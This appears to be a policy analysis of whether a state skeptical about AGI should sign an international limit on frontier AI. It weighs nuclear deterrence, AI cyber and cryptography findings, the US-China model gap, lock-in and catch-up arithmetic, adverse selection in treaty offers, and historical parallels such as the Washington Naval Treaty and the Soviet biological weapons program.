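Nuclear weapons protect a state only where its threat to use them is believable. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake. But no government could convincingly threaten nuclear war over a tariff or a stolen database. North Korea's arsenal has kept out invaders, but it has not made the country rich.

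Deterrence therefore does little against slower growth or weaker bargaining power, and protects only partly against conventional and cyber inferiority. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or land of marginal value from a nuclear one. If one side could find every intrusion into its own networks while disabling its opponent's command and surveillance systems, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

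A non-nuclear state has none of this protection unless an ally provides it. If that ally is the state with AGI, it may attach conditions to its guarantee, and the non-nuclear state would again lose bargaining power. If the ally has no AGI, the guarantee depends on whether the ally's arsenal would survive and whether it would risk its own cities to defend another state.

Fearon's countermeasures protect a nuclear arsenal only if the government pays for them in time, and he notes that politics and organization will determine how fast that happens. A government that doubts AGI has little reason to pay to hide its launchers from it, so its arsenal could be easier to disable than Fearon's argument assumes.

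### What the cyber tests show

The strongest recent evidence about the risk of falling behind in cyber capabilities comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike the institute's earlier test networks, no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended network.

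The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The model formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built its own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

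The test conditions made the attack easier. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a different evaluation, which used real software and hardware. The model's success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category.

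OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute considers its results consistent with a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is only one simulated network, so it is better evidence for the second condition than for the first.

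These results make it plausible that a state with better AI could break into many company networks in another state at low cost. Coercing that state would be harder. The attacker would have to threaten damage serious enough to change the target's policy, and convince the target that it could carry out the threat. Revealing a way in to prove this would help the target close it. The attacker might also have to keep causing damage while the target's engineers repaired the systems. Zero Energy tested none of this, and breaking into a company doesn't show that an AI could disable nuclear forces disconnected from outside networks.

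A state without its own frontier laboratory may also be able to buy AI for defense, if the supplier will sell it. But an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (quoted in Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). In November the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none exploited new weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). So far, real attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply.

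### What the cryptography findings show

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies informed the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

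The findings show how a state with leading laboratories can learn something of great military value before other states know there is anything to learn. A less friendly government could have kept the discovery secret and used it. Changing the encryption now can't protect old messages that someone has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. A state that could read its rival's diplomatic messages would know which concessions the rival was prepared to make, so the discovery matters for bargaining power as well as military strength.

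But the companies have not disclosed which systems are affected or how practical an attack would be, so the announcement doesn't show that anyone can now read a government's secrets at will. States can also already switch to the newer encryption standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. A state that delays the switch because it doubts AI is therefore taking an avoidable risk. Even if an attack worked perfectly, reading a state's messages would not by itself disable its weapons or force it to obey.

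### What happens if a skeptic changes its mind late

Leaders' beliefs about AGI could also do harm. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence and stability than how close it is or what it will do. A state might attack its rival's laboratories or data centers to prevent a decisive advantage that was never possible.

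A confident skeptic has no reason to make such an attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use afterward. The danger arises if China loses that confidence. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might plausibly feel the same desperation if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

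Fearon warns that short timelines to AGI could lead to panicked responses. A government that recognizes late that AGI is coming has little time to respond, even if AGI took decades to arrive, because it has spent those decades preparing for something else. Patell and Guest note that a rival of the United States might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the US is on track to get one, or that the US would use it to threaten other countries' survival. A skeptical state relies mainly on the first two doubts, and it would lose both at once if it changed its mind. Its remaining reassurance would be whatever promises of restraint the leading state had made.

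By then the government may have few good options. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI project behind it, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports deterrence but questions whether it could halt progress permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A state that had ignored AGI for years would be more likely to be left with only that threat, and would have less time to decide what to do.

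### Estimates for a nuclear and a non-nuclear state

The estimates below use the decision table's scale, on which losing control of AI is a harm of 100. They are rough judgments that assume the rival has a controllable AGI that spreads fast. Each probability is the chance that the state suffers that grade of harm and nothing worse.

| Worst loss suffered | Size of loss | Probability, nuclear state | Probability, non-nuclear state |
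|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 5 | 30% | 30% |
| Weaker bargaining power | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Conventional and cyber inferiority | 25 | 27% | 10% |
| Loss of sovereignty | 80 | 3% | 20% |
| **Expected loss** | | **about 15** | **24** |

The table's estimates of the chance of losing sovereignty follow the three steps of the argument for a decisive advantage. They are based on an assumed 50 percent chance that automated research puts the rival far ahead, and a 40 percent chance that the rival then fields new weapons before the state can respond. A non-nuclear state loses its sovereignty if both happen, so its risk is 20 percent. A nuclear state loses its sovereignty only if the rival can also disable its arsenal. The assumed chance of that is 15 percent, which reduces the nuclear state's risk to 3 percent.

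On these numbers, more than four-fifths of the nuclear state's expected loss comes from harms short of losing sovereignty, and its arsenal does little to prevent most of them. Even if the chance of disabling the arsenal were 50 percent instead of 15, the expected loss would rise only to between 18 and 19. For the non-nuclear state, two-thirds of the expected loss comes from the possible loss of sovereignty, so the first two steps of the argument matter much more in its case.

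An adviser can use these losses to recalculate L, the regret of signing. If w is the state's chance of winning the race after refusing, V the value of victory, and D the loss if its rival wins, then

L = w × (V + D) + any extra loss because signing left the state weaker.

The original table had w at 8 percent, V at 80 and D at 20, with no extra loss, so L was 8. Reducing D to 15 for a nuclear state lowers L only to 7.6. But if the convinced state also has nuclear weapons, defeating it would be worth less, because its arsenal would protect it too. Also cutting V to 40 lowers L to 4.4, and the probability of decisive AGI at which the state should refuse rises from 11 percent to about 19 percent.

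A non-nuclear state with no chance of winning has no regret from giving up the race. If signing raised its chance of losing sovereignty from 20 to 25 percent and lowered its chance of inferiority by the same amount, L would be 2.75 and the break-even probability about 27 percent. It could suffer more than the nuclear state but would have less reason to regret signing. A strong program of its own would give it more reason. With an 8 percent chance of winning and V at 40, its regret would be about 5 even if signing did not weaken it further.

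These figures exclude the risk of a war started in panic. If changing its mind late gave a nuclear state a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as losing control of AI, the state's expected loss would rise from about 15 to 19. This increase is slightly larger than the one from assuming that the rival has a 50 percent chance of disabling the state's arsenal.

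## How a limit could leave the state permanently behind

Lock-in means that a state stays behind its rival even after it has changed its mind and is free to compete. This can happen to a state that never signed a limit. If a state does sign one and later finds itself further behind, only the part of the change that the treaty caused counts toward its regret. To estimate that part, an adviser needs to forecast how far the state would have fallen behind without the treaty.

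China's position in late 2026 shows why the forecast matters. Chinese laboratories are slowing down even though no frontier limit exists. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. The article's sources blame the slowdown on American companies' defenses against copying and on a US rule, in force since November 19, that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. If China had signed a frontier limit in October, the limit's critics would now be blaming it for these delays.

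Suppose a state is seven months behind the leader when it signs and 20 months behind when the treaty ends. If it would have been 15 months behind without the treaty, signing set it back five months. A treaty that slowed the leader more than the state could leave the state closer to the leader than it would otherwise have been.

### How each form of limit changes the gap

Of the usual designs, a common ceiling on training compute is the best for a follower, because the leader has to stop at the ceiling while the follower can keep growing until it gets there too. But the leader's models could still be better when both train with the same compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a ceiling would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. If the leader's methods get three times as much out of each chip,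 the follower would need three times the permitted compute to match it. The leader can also run more copies of its models if it has more chips, since a ceiling on training doesn't restrict how many copies it runs. And a skeptical state may never train models as large as the ceiling allows, because it sees no reason to.

A pause on large training runs that still allows research helps whichever side keeps researching. Suppose research doubles the efficiency of training every year, and only the state that expects AGI continues it. After a two-year pause, that state would get four times as much from the same chips. The skeptical state would probably have moved its researchers to other work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of computing power, because laboratories find them by running experiments. Anthropic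 competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in stressing the importance of chips. If the paper is right, though, a pause that permits small experiments also favors the side with more chips.

A state that is below a capability threshold when the treaty takes effect can be stuck there. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. An AI treaty would have the same effect if it let the leading state keep using a model that had already crossed the threshold.

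Cyber tests from July 2026 show how unevenly a limit could affect Chinese and American developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of success. The most capable American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. A treaty threshold set at that ability would have stopped Chinese developers from reaching it when American companies already had. If the treaty also made the leader withdraw its model, the threshold would be closer to an equal limit on both sides.

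### The Washington ratios

A limit set as a fixed ratio is designed to preserve the gap between states. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. The treaty applied the same ratio to aircraft carriers, allowing the United States and Britain 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000.

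These limits left Japan 210,000 tons behind the United States in capital ships. Doubling every limit would have kept the ratio the same but widened the gap to 420,000 tons. This mattered little in the 1920s because battleship fleets grow slowly, but the stock of AI chips grows so fast that the gap would widen every year under a fixed ratio.

The treaty may not have left Japan weaker than it would otherwise have been. Many Japanese naval officers wanted 70 percent of American strength and resented getting 60. But the United States had a much larger economy and a big shipbuilding program already under way. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan would lose a building race. If he was right, the treaty kept Japan's navy closer in strength to the American navy than a race would have.

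Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which ended on December 31, 1936. Japan could then build as many warships as it liked, but leaving the treaty could not fix its naval inferiority, which came from having far less industry than the United States. During the Pacific War, American shipyards turned out carriers much faster than Japan could replace its losses.

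The carrier limits are the closest parallel to a skeptic's decision about AGI, because in 1922 nobody knew that carriers would prove decisive. The treaty classed existing carriers as experimental and let navies replace them at any age. Japan accepted a smaller share, 81,000 tons, but used it well. It converted two large hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap, and it trained pilots and developed tactics, which the treaty did not restrict. By 1941 it could send six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor. A government that thought carriers were unimportant might have accepted the same limit and built little.

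For AI, the starting ratio would matter more than the principle of using one. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. The United States would be unlikely to offer a 5:3 ratio, because it would let China close most of that gap if it could get the chips. An 11:1 ratio would make permanent a shortage that export controls helped create.

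### How far behind China is now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag is how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because it chose its tests in advance and included some that aren't public.

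Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index compares models by their Arena scores, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000, and that China has since nearly closed the gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

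A model can please users without matching the leader on harder work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's text leaderboard while costing 40 percent less. A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A government worried about its security should give more weight to the network attack result.

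The latest figures suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening again. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (Huxiu, 2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reports that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking on December 8. The best one trailed the leader by 18 points, up from four in January. This is partly due to a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that a model carries out by itself. But the best American score also rose by seven points in a little over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

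Seven months is therefore a reasonable starting estimate of the gap between released models, though it may be a little low. The gap between the best models each side has internally could be larger or smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses, and outsiders can't compare those models with whatever Chinese companies haven't released.

The seven-month figure also applies to a follower that is competing as hard as it can. A state that has stopped competing can't use it to estimate its catch-up time, which is how long it would need, after deciding to compete again, to reach the level its rival has by then.

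### Why fast following may stop working

Many skeptics expect to copy AGI if it turns out to matter. Copying has worked fairly well so far, but mostly because the leading developers sell access to their models and others publish theirs.

Distillation, which trains a model on a more capable model's answers, depends on that access. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, reports that Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms, and that Anthropic's disclosures cite roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the firms, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. These are a competitor's allegations, but there is other evidence of the practice. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown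 rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

Nobody knows how much of China's progress came from distillation. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and notes that benchmark scores can't distinguish them from copied ability, but one of The Business Times' sources said that better defenses against distillation contributed to Z.AI's delay. Copying may also miss some abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tasks. That would make sense if the American models refused to answer questions that could have taught a copy those skills.

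If the leader keeps its best model inside the laboratory, its rivals cannot train their own models on that model's answers. A government that believed it had AGI, and that AGI would decide the balance of power, would have a strong reason to order this. The skeptical state could therefore lose this way of catching up just as it changed its mind and needed it.

Open models are a safer source because nobody can recall a copy once a state has downloaded it. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On cyber tasks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months. But the models in that cyber estimate are Chinese, so a smaller state that relies on them needs China to keep building and releasing them. A limit that China signed could slow those releases,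 and Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

Published research is the slowest of these sources to disappear, since papers stay available and researchers talk, but it is also the least complete. A paper can describe a new training method and omit the failed attempts, the data preparation and the many small adjustments that made it work. A laboratory under government secrecy might not publish at all.

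### What a state loses while it stands still

The people who know how to train frontier models will leave if they have none to train. Some will join foreign laboratories, and others will take jobs where their skills go out of date. Much of their knowledge is tacit, learned by doing and seldom written down. The United States lost this kind of knowledge about Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads. American auditors reported in 2009 that when the country needed more, few records of the manufacturing process remained and almost all of the experienced staff had retired or left. Making the material again took years, although the country had made it before and had plenty of money. AI methods change much faster than warhead materials do, so a team that had been away for three years would have to learn new methods as well as recover the old ones.

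Chips could take longer to replace than staff. A state that stops ordering them loses its place in suppliers' queues, and its own chipmakers lose the customers who would have paid for better factories. If the state later left the treaty, no one would be obliged to sell to it. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. Most of China's chip shortage does not come from a decision to stop ordering or making chips, and a limit would add to the shortage only if it led China to buy or make fewer than it otherwise could.

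The investment a state needs to catch up also grows while it waits. Epoch AI estimates that the leading data center in mid-2024 had computing power equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that the largest in 2026 will have the equivalent of 1.4 million. A state that owned the world's best data center in mid-2024 and then stopped building would need 14 times as much computing power to match the leader in 2026. A frontier limit would keep this gap from growing only if it covered data centers. If it covered only training runs, the convinced state could keep building data centers to run its existing models, then use them for training when the treaty ended.

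Building the sites can be quick. Finke cites about four months for the fastest completed frontier data center and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Both are best cases. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* explains that xAI finished its first site in 122 days by reusing a closed factory, whereas comparable projects by other companies took around 15 months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says only that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. All of these builders could buy the most advanced American chips. China, and any other state that Washington refused to supply, might finish a data center building long before it had the chips to put inside.

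A rival that automates its AI research, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, could also pull away during that time. Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to strengthen the effect, because more chips allow more experiments and the resulting models help build their successors. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from less than 1 percent to 26 percent, though that share doesn't measure speed either.

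The company that makes this argument thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts now, but it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

### A follower that restarts seven months behind

Suppose a skeptical state changes its mind when it is seven months behind. One unit of progress is what the leader achieves in a month at today's speed, so the gap starts at seven units. If the leader moves at speed v and the follower at speed f, the gap after t months is

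7 + (v − f) × t.

A speed of 1 is today's pace. A follower might manage 1.5 while it can still copy the leader, because repeating a result is easier than finding it. A leader might reach 2 with AI doing much of the research. The independent evaluator METR recently estimated a speedup of about that size on well-specified tasks at Anthropic. The table's last column assumes the follower makes no progress for the first 12 months because it has to rebuild its data centers and teams.

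| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months | Gap after 24 months, with 12 spent rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 31 | 43 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 13 | 19 | 37 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 31 |

A follower that only matches the leader's speed never catches up. If the leader stays at today's pace and the follower can move at 1.5 times that pace by copying, the gap closes in 14 months. If the follower must first spend a year rebuilding, closing the gap takes 50 months, including that year. If the leader doubles its speed, the follower falls further behind even while copying.

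If the state would have kept a working program without the treaty, the last two columns also show how much of the gap the treaty caused. When both sides move at today's speed, the lost year accounts for 12 of the 19 units. When the leader moves twice as fast as the follower, the lost year accounts for 12 of the 43 units, and the state would have been 31 units behind without signing. An accelerating rival would therefore make the gap much wider without increasing the part that signing caused.

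Measuring the gap in months can hide this acceleration at first. Suppose the follower restarts seven units of ability behind and advances one unit a month, just as the leader doubles its speed from one unit a month to two. Seven months later, the follower reaches the level the leader had at the restart, so it is still seven months behind by a measure like Epoch AI's. But the leader has advanced 14 units in that time, doubling the gap in ability from seven units to 14, and a government that tracked only the months would miss this.

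The gap then keeps growing unless the follower gets the same speedup. If the follower speeds up when it reaches the level at which the leader's speed doubled, the gap stops growing at 14 units. If it first spends a year rebuilding, it reaches that level after 19 months and the gap stops growing at 38 units. The follower then stays behind by that amount, and falls further behind only if the leader accelerates again.

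A state that fell behind would still catch up eventually if the leader's progress slowed, perhaps because experiments could not go any faster or the remaining problems were much harder. A technical lead alone may therefore not be permanent. But the leader could make it permanent by using its time ahead to cut off the other state's supply of chips, hire away its researchers, or threaten it until it stopped trying to catch up.

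## How a better-informed partner could exploit the agreement

A skeptical state can fall behind even under a limit that both sides negotiated honestly. It faces more risks if its partner knows more about AI. The partner can choose when to offer a treaty, help write the terms, and judge better than the skeptic what it would gain by breaking them.

### What the offer reveals

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so their home government can learn about new capabilities before other governments do. If that government offers trade concessions in exchange for a limit, the skeptical state should consider what it may have learned from unreleased models.

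Economists call this problem adverse selection. The better-informed side is most eager to make a deal when the deal is bad for the other side. For example, the owner of a used car knows its faults and is most willing to accept an average price when the car is worse than average.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved a strict version of this idea, known as the no-trade theorem. In it, risk-averse traders have already made every mutually beneficial exchange. Some of them then receive private information, and they all agree on how to interpret information of that kind. The theorem shows that this information can't lead to any new trade if everyone knows that everyone accepts the deal, knows that the others know it, and so on. The traders can now gain from each other only by winning a bet, so anyone offered a bet should suspect that the other side has good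 reason to expect to win.

Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which two people consider a one-dollar bet. Each has a private clue that makes winning look two-thirds likely, so both would accept if they ignored each other's reasoning. But each can work out which clues would make the other refuse. Once both have done this, they would both accept only when the odds are actually even, so neither will bet if they dislike risk at all.

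A skeptical state can apply the same reasoning to a treaty. Suppose it puts the probability of decisive AGI at 10 percent. It thinks its rival would make a generous offer with a probability of 60 percent if AGI is going to be decisive, since the rival's unreleased models would probably show signs of it, and 20 percent if not. After receiving the offer, the skeptic should raise its own probability to

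(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25 percent.

The decision table's break-even probability was about 11 percent with the uncontrollable world left out, so a state that was ready to sign should refuse once it receives the offer. The rival might respond by tripling the gain from signing, which raises the break-even probability to 27 percent, but a more generous offer is also stronger evidence that AGI is decisive. If the rival is five times as likely to make that offer when AGI is decisive as when it is not, the skeptic's probability rises to 36 percent, and the skeptic should still refuse.

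### Why the offer may reveal less

The no-trade theorem assumes that traders have already made every mutually beneficial trade. Two rival governments have not, because they have never had a market for betting on AGI. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* notes that the simplest no-trade result also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs. Milgrom and Stokey allow different starting beliefs, but in their model the traders have already acted on those differences before any private information arrives. For two governments that have always disagreed about AGI, a treaty may be the first chance to act on that disagreement. Both can then expect to gain, and the offer need not reflect secret knowledge.

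An adviser can check what the rival's officials said in earlier years for signs that the offer reflects new information. A government that has warned about AGI for a decade reveals little by proposing a limit. If the skeptic thinks such a government has a 60 percent chance of making the offer if AGI is decisive and a 50 percent chance if it is not, the offer should raise the skeptic's estimate that AGI is decisive only from 10 to 12 percent. A government that ignored the subject until last month and now urgently wants a treaty has probably learned something.

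The convinced state may also want protection from accidents. The theorem leaves out this motive because it assumes that traders have already bought all the insurance they want. A limit that reduces the chance of anyone losing control of an AI can help both parties, so neither has to lose by signing. The offer is still bad news about AGI, but the danger may be one that the treaty would reduce. If the skeptic now puts the probability of decisive AGI at 25 percent, the table's payoffs favor signing when AGI would be uncontrollable in more than about one in twenty of those cases.

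The terms a government proposes suggest its motive. A government that mainly fears accidents should be willing to stop its own most advanced work and share what it knows about controlling AI. One that wants an advantage will try to exempt the models it already has and keep its rival short of chips. Both motives can appear in the same proposal. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used a September essay both to call for the industry to slow down and to ask Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

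### Terms built on private knowledge

A partner that knows more can exploit the skeptic by proposing a limit that it knows will not restrain it. Suppose published research suggests that training an AGI would take 10²⁸ calculations. The parties set the ceiling at 10²⁷, and the skeptic believes this leaves a tenfold safety margin. If the convinced state's laboratories have unpublished methods that are 20 times as efficient, they need only 5 × 10²⁶ calculations and can build AGI without violating the agreement.

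A better-informed state can exploit capability thresholds in the same way. The state with the strongest models knows which abilities appear early in training, which tests miss them, and which apparently harmless abilities turn out to matter. For example, a government that knew early about the cryptographic weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found could accept a strict ban on AI that finds software flaws, but ask for an exemption for mathematical research. A skeptical negotiator would probably see nothing wrong with the exemption.

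The skeptic can test its partner by asking for a ceiling half as high. Strong resistance suggests the partner has a use for the upper half of the permitted range, although it may only be protecting ordinary commercial products. Rights to information about the partner's unreleased models would help more, but the skeptic needs that information before agreeing to the limits.

### Biological weapons after 1969

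The United States gave up biological weapons just as its program was succeeding. President Richard Nixon renounced them on November 25, 1969, after 25 years of development, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, and extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. One official reason was that the weapons were unpredictable. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that Nixon's declaration gave the impression that the program had failed to produce usable weapons, when it had produced them. The sacrifice also seemed small because the country had a large nuclear arsenal. It destroyed its biological stockpile over the next few years and continued defensive research.

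Britain, which had also ended its program, proposed a treaty to ban these weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Nixon signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and it took effect on March 26, 1975 (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The convention did not provide for inspections.

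Moscow decided to build a large biological weapons program based on new biotechnology at about the time the United States was giving up its own (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The Soviet Union had started FERMENT, a project to develop weapons with genetic engineering, before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect (*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

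The Soviet biological weapons program was huge, and most of it had a civilian cover. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants. The institutes and plants worked under the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* describes capabilities far beyond those of any other known program, including genetically altered microbes that resisted antibiotics.

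Western governments had largely stopped looking for biological weapons. Davis writes that they moved or retired their experts, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. Anthrax escaped at the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, yet a senior British official still described the biological weapons threat as nebulous that year. The West learned the full scale of the Soviet program only after senior Soviet scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program existed in 1992, about 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention (*A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*).

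*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, Moscow appears to have increased its production of anthrax weapons because it falsely believed the United States was doing the same. Without inspections, American compliance with the treaty did not reassure Moscow. Even if a skeptical state stops its frontier work, its partner might cheat because it assumes the skeptic is cheating too.

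The United States suffered little in the end. Its nuclear arsenal gave Moscow a strong reason not to use the weapons, and its defensive research preserved some of the relevant expertise. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and its successor states cut or ended funding for the program, but the United States could not have counted on this when it signed.

The United States probably also lost little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon had renounced the weapons more than two years before the convention existed, and keeping an American stockpile would not have stopped the Soviet program. Western governments made a more serious mistake when they stopped looking for Soviet weapons. The convention did not require this, and they could have given up their own weapons while still paying people to look for Soviet ones.

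A secret AI program could do more harm than a secret biological weapons program because the state running it could benefit without starting a war. That state could use the AI to strengthen its economy, break into its rival's networks and build better AI, none of which it could do with a stock of anthrax. If the rival took 20 years to discover the cheating, as the West did with biological weapons, it would almost certainly be too late.

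The largest data centers use as much power as a city, so they would be harder to hide than the Soviet Union's buildings were. But the Soviet Union hid much of its program in institutes that everyone could see, by misrepresenting the work inside them. A data center that serves customers by day could similarly train a forbidden model at night. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that companies could train models covertly in private data centers and that outsiders would struggle to detect advances in algorithms.

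### A higher price at renegotiation

The partner could also keep to the treaty, grow stronger under it, and demand better terms at the next review. Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models this problem. Two states repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, one state demands a share, and the other accepts or goes to war. The territory each state holds affects its chance of winning a war in the next round, so every concession weakens the state that makes it.

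If all the land is equally useful in war, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Let x be the share held by the state making demands, c the other side's cost of war, and δ the value it puts on the next round relative to this one. The largest demand that the other side will accept is then

new x = old x + c × (1 − δ)².

Suppose the states start with half the territory each, δ is 0.9, and the damage from a war would equal the weaker state's gain from holding the whole territory for one round. The stronger state can take one percentage point per round. The weaker state accepts each loss because one point isn't worth a war, and after 50 rounds it has nothing left. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term from the economist Thomas Schelling.

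The outcome depends on how much a shift in resources changes the odds of winning. With the same numbers, the model gives these results.

| Change in the odds for each point of territory | What the stronger state takes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Its share levels off near 70 percent |
| 1 point | Everything, after 50 rounds |
| 1.5 points | Everything, after 30 rounds |

In this version, one state makes every demand. Fearon shows that the pattern also holds under many other bargaining rules, at least when small gains shift the odds sharply and the starting shares are unequal enough. The weaker side then loses all or nearly all of its territory. The process would probably stop before a state with a secure nuclear arsenal lost its sovereignty.

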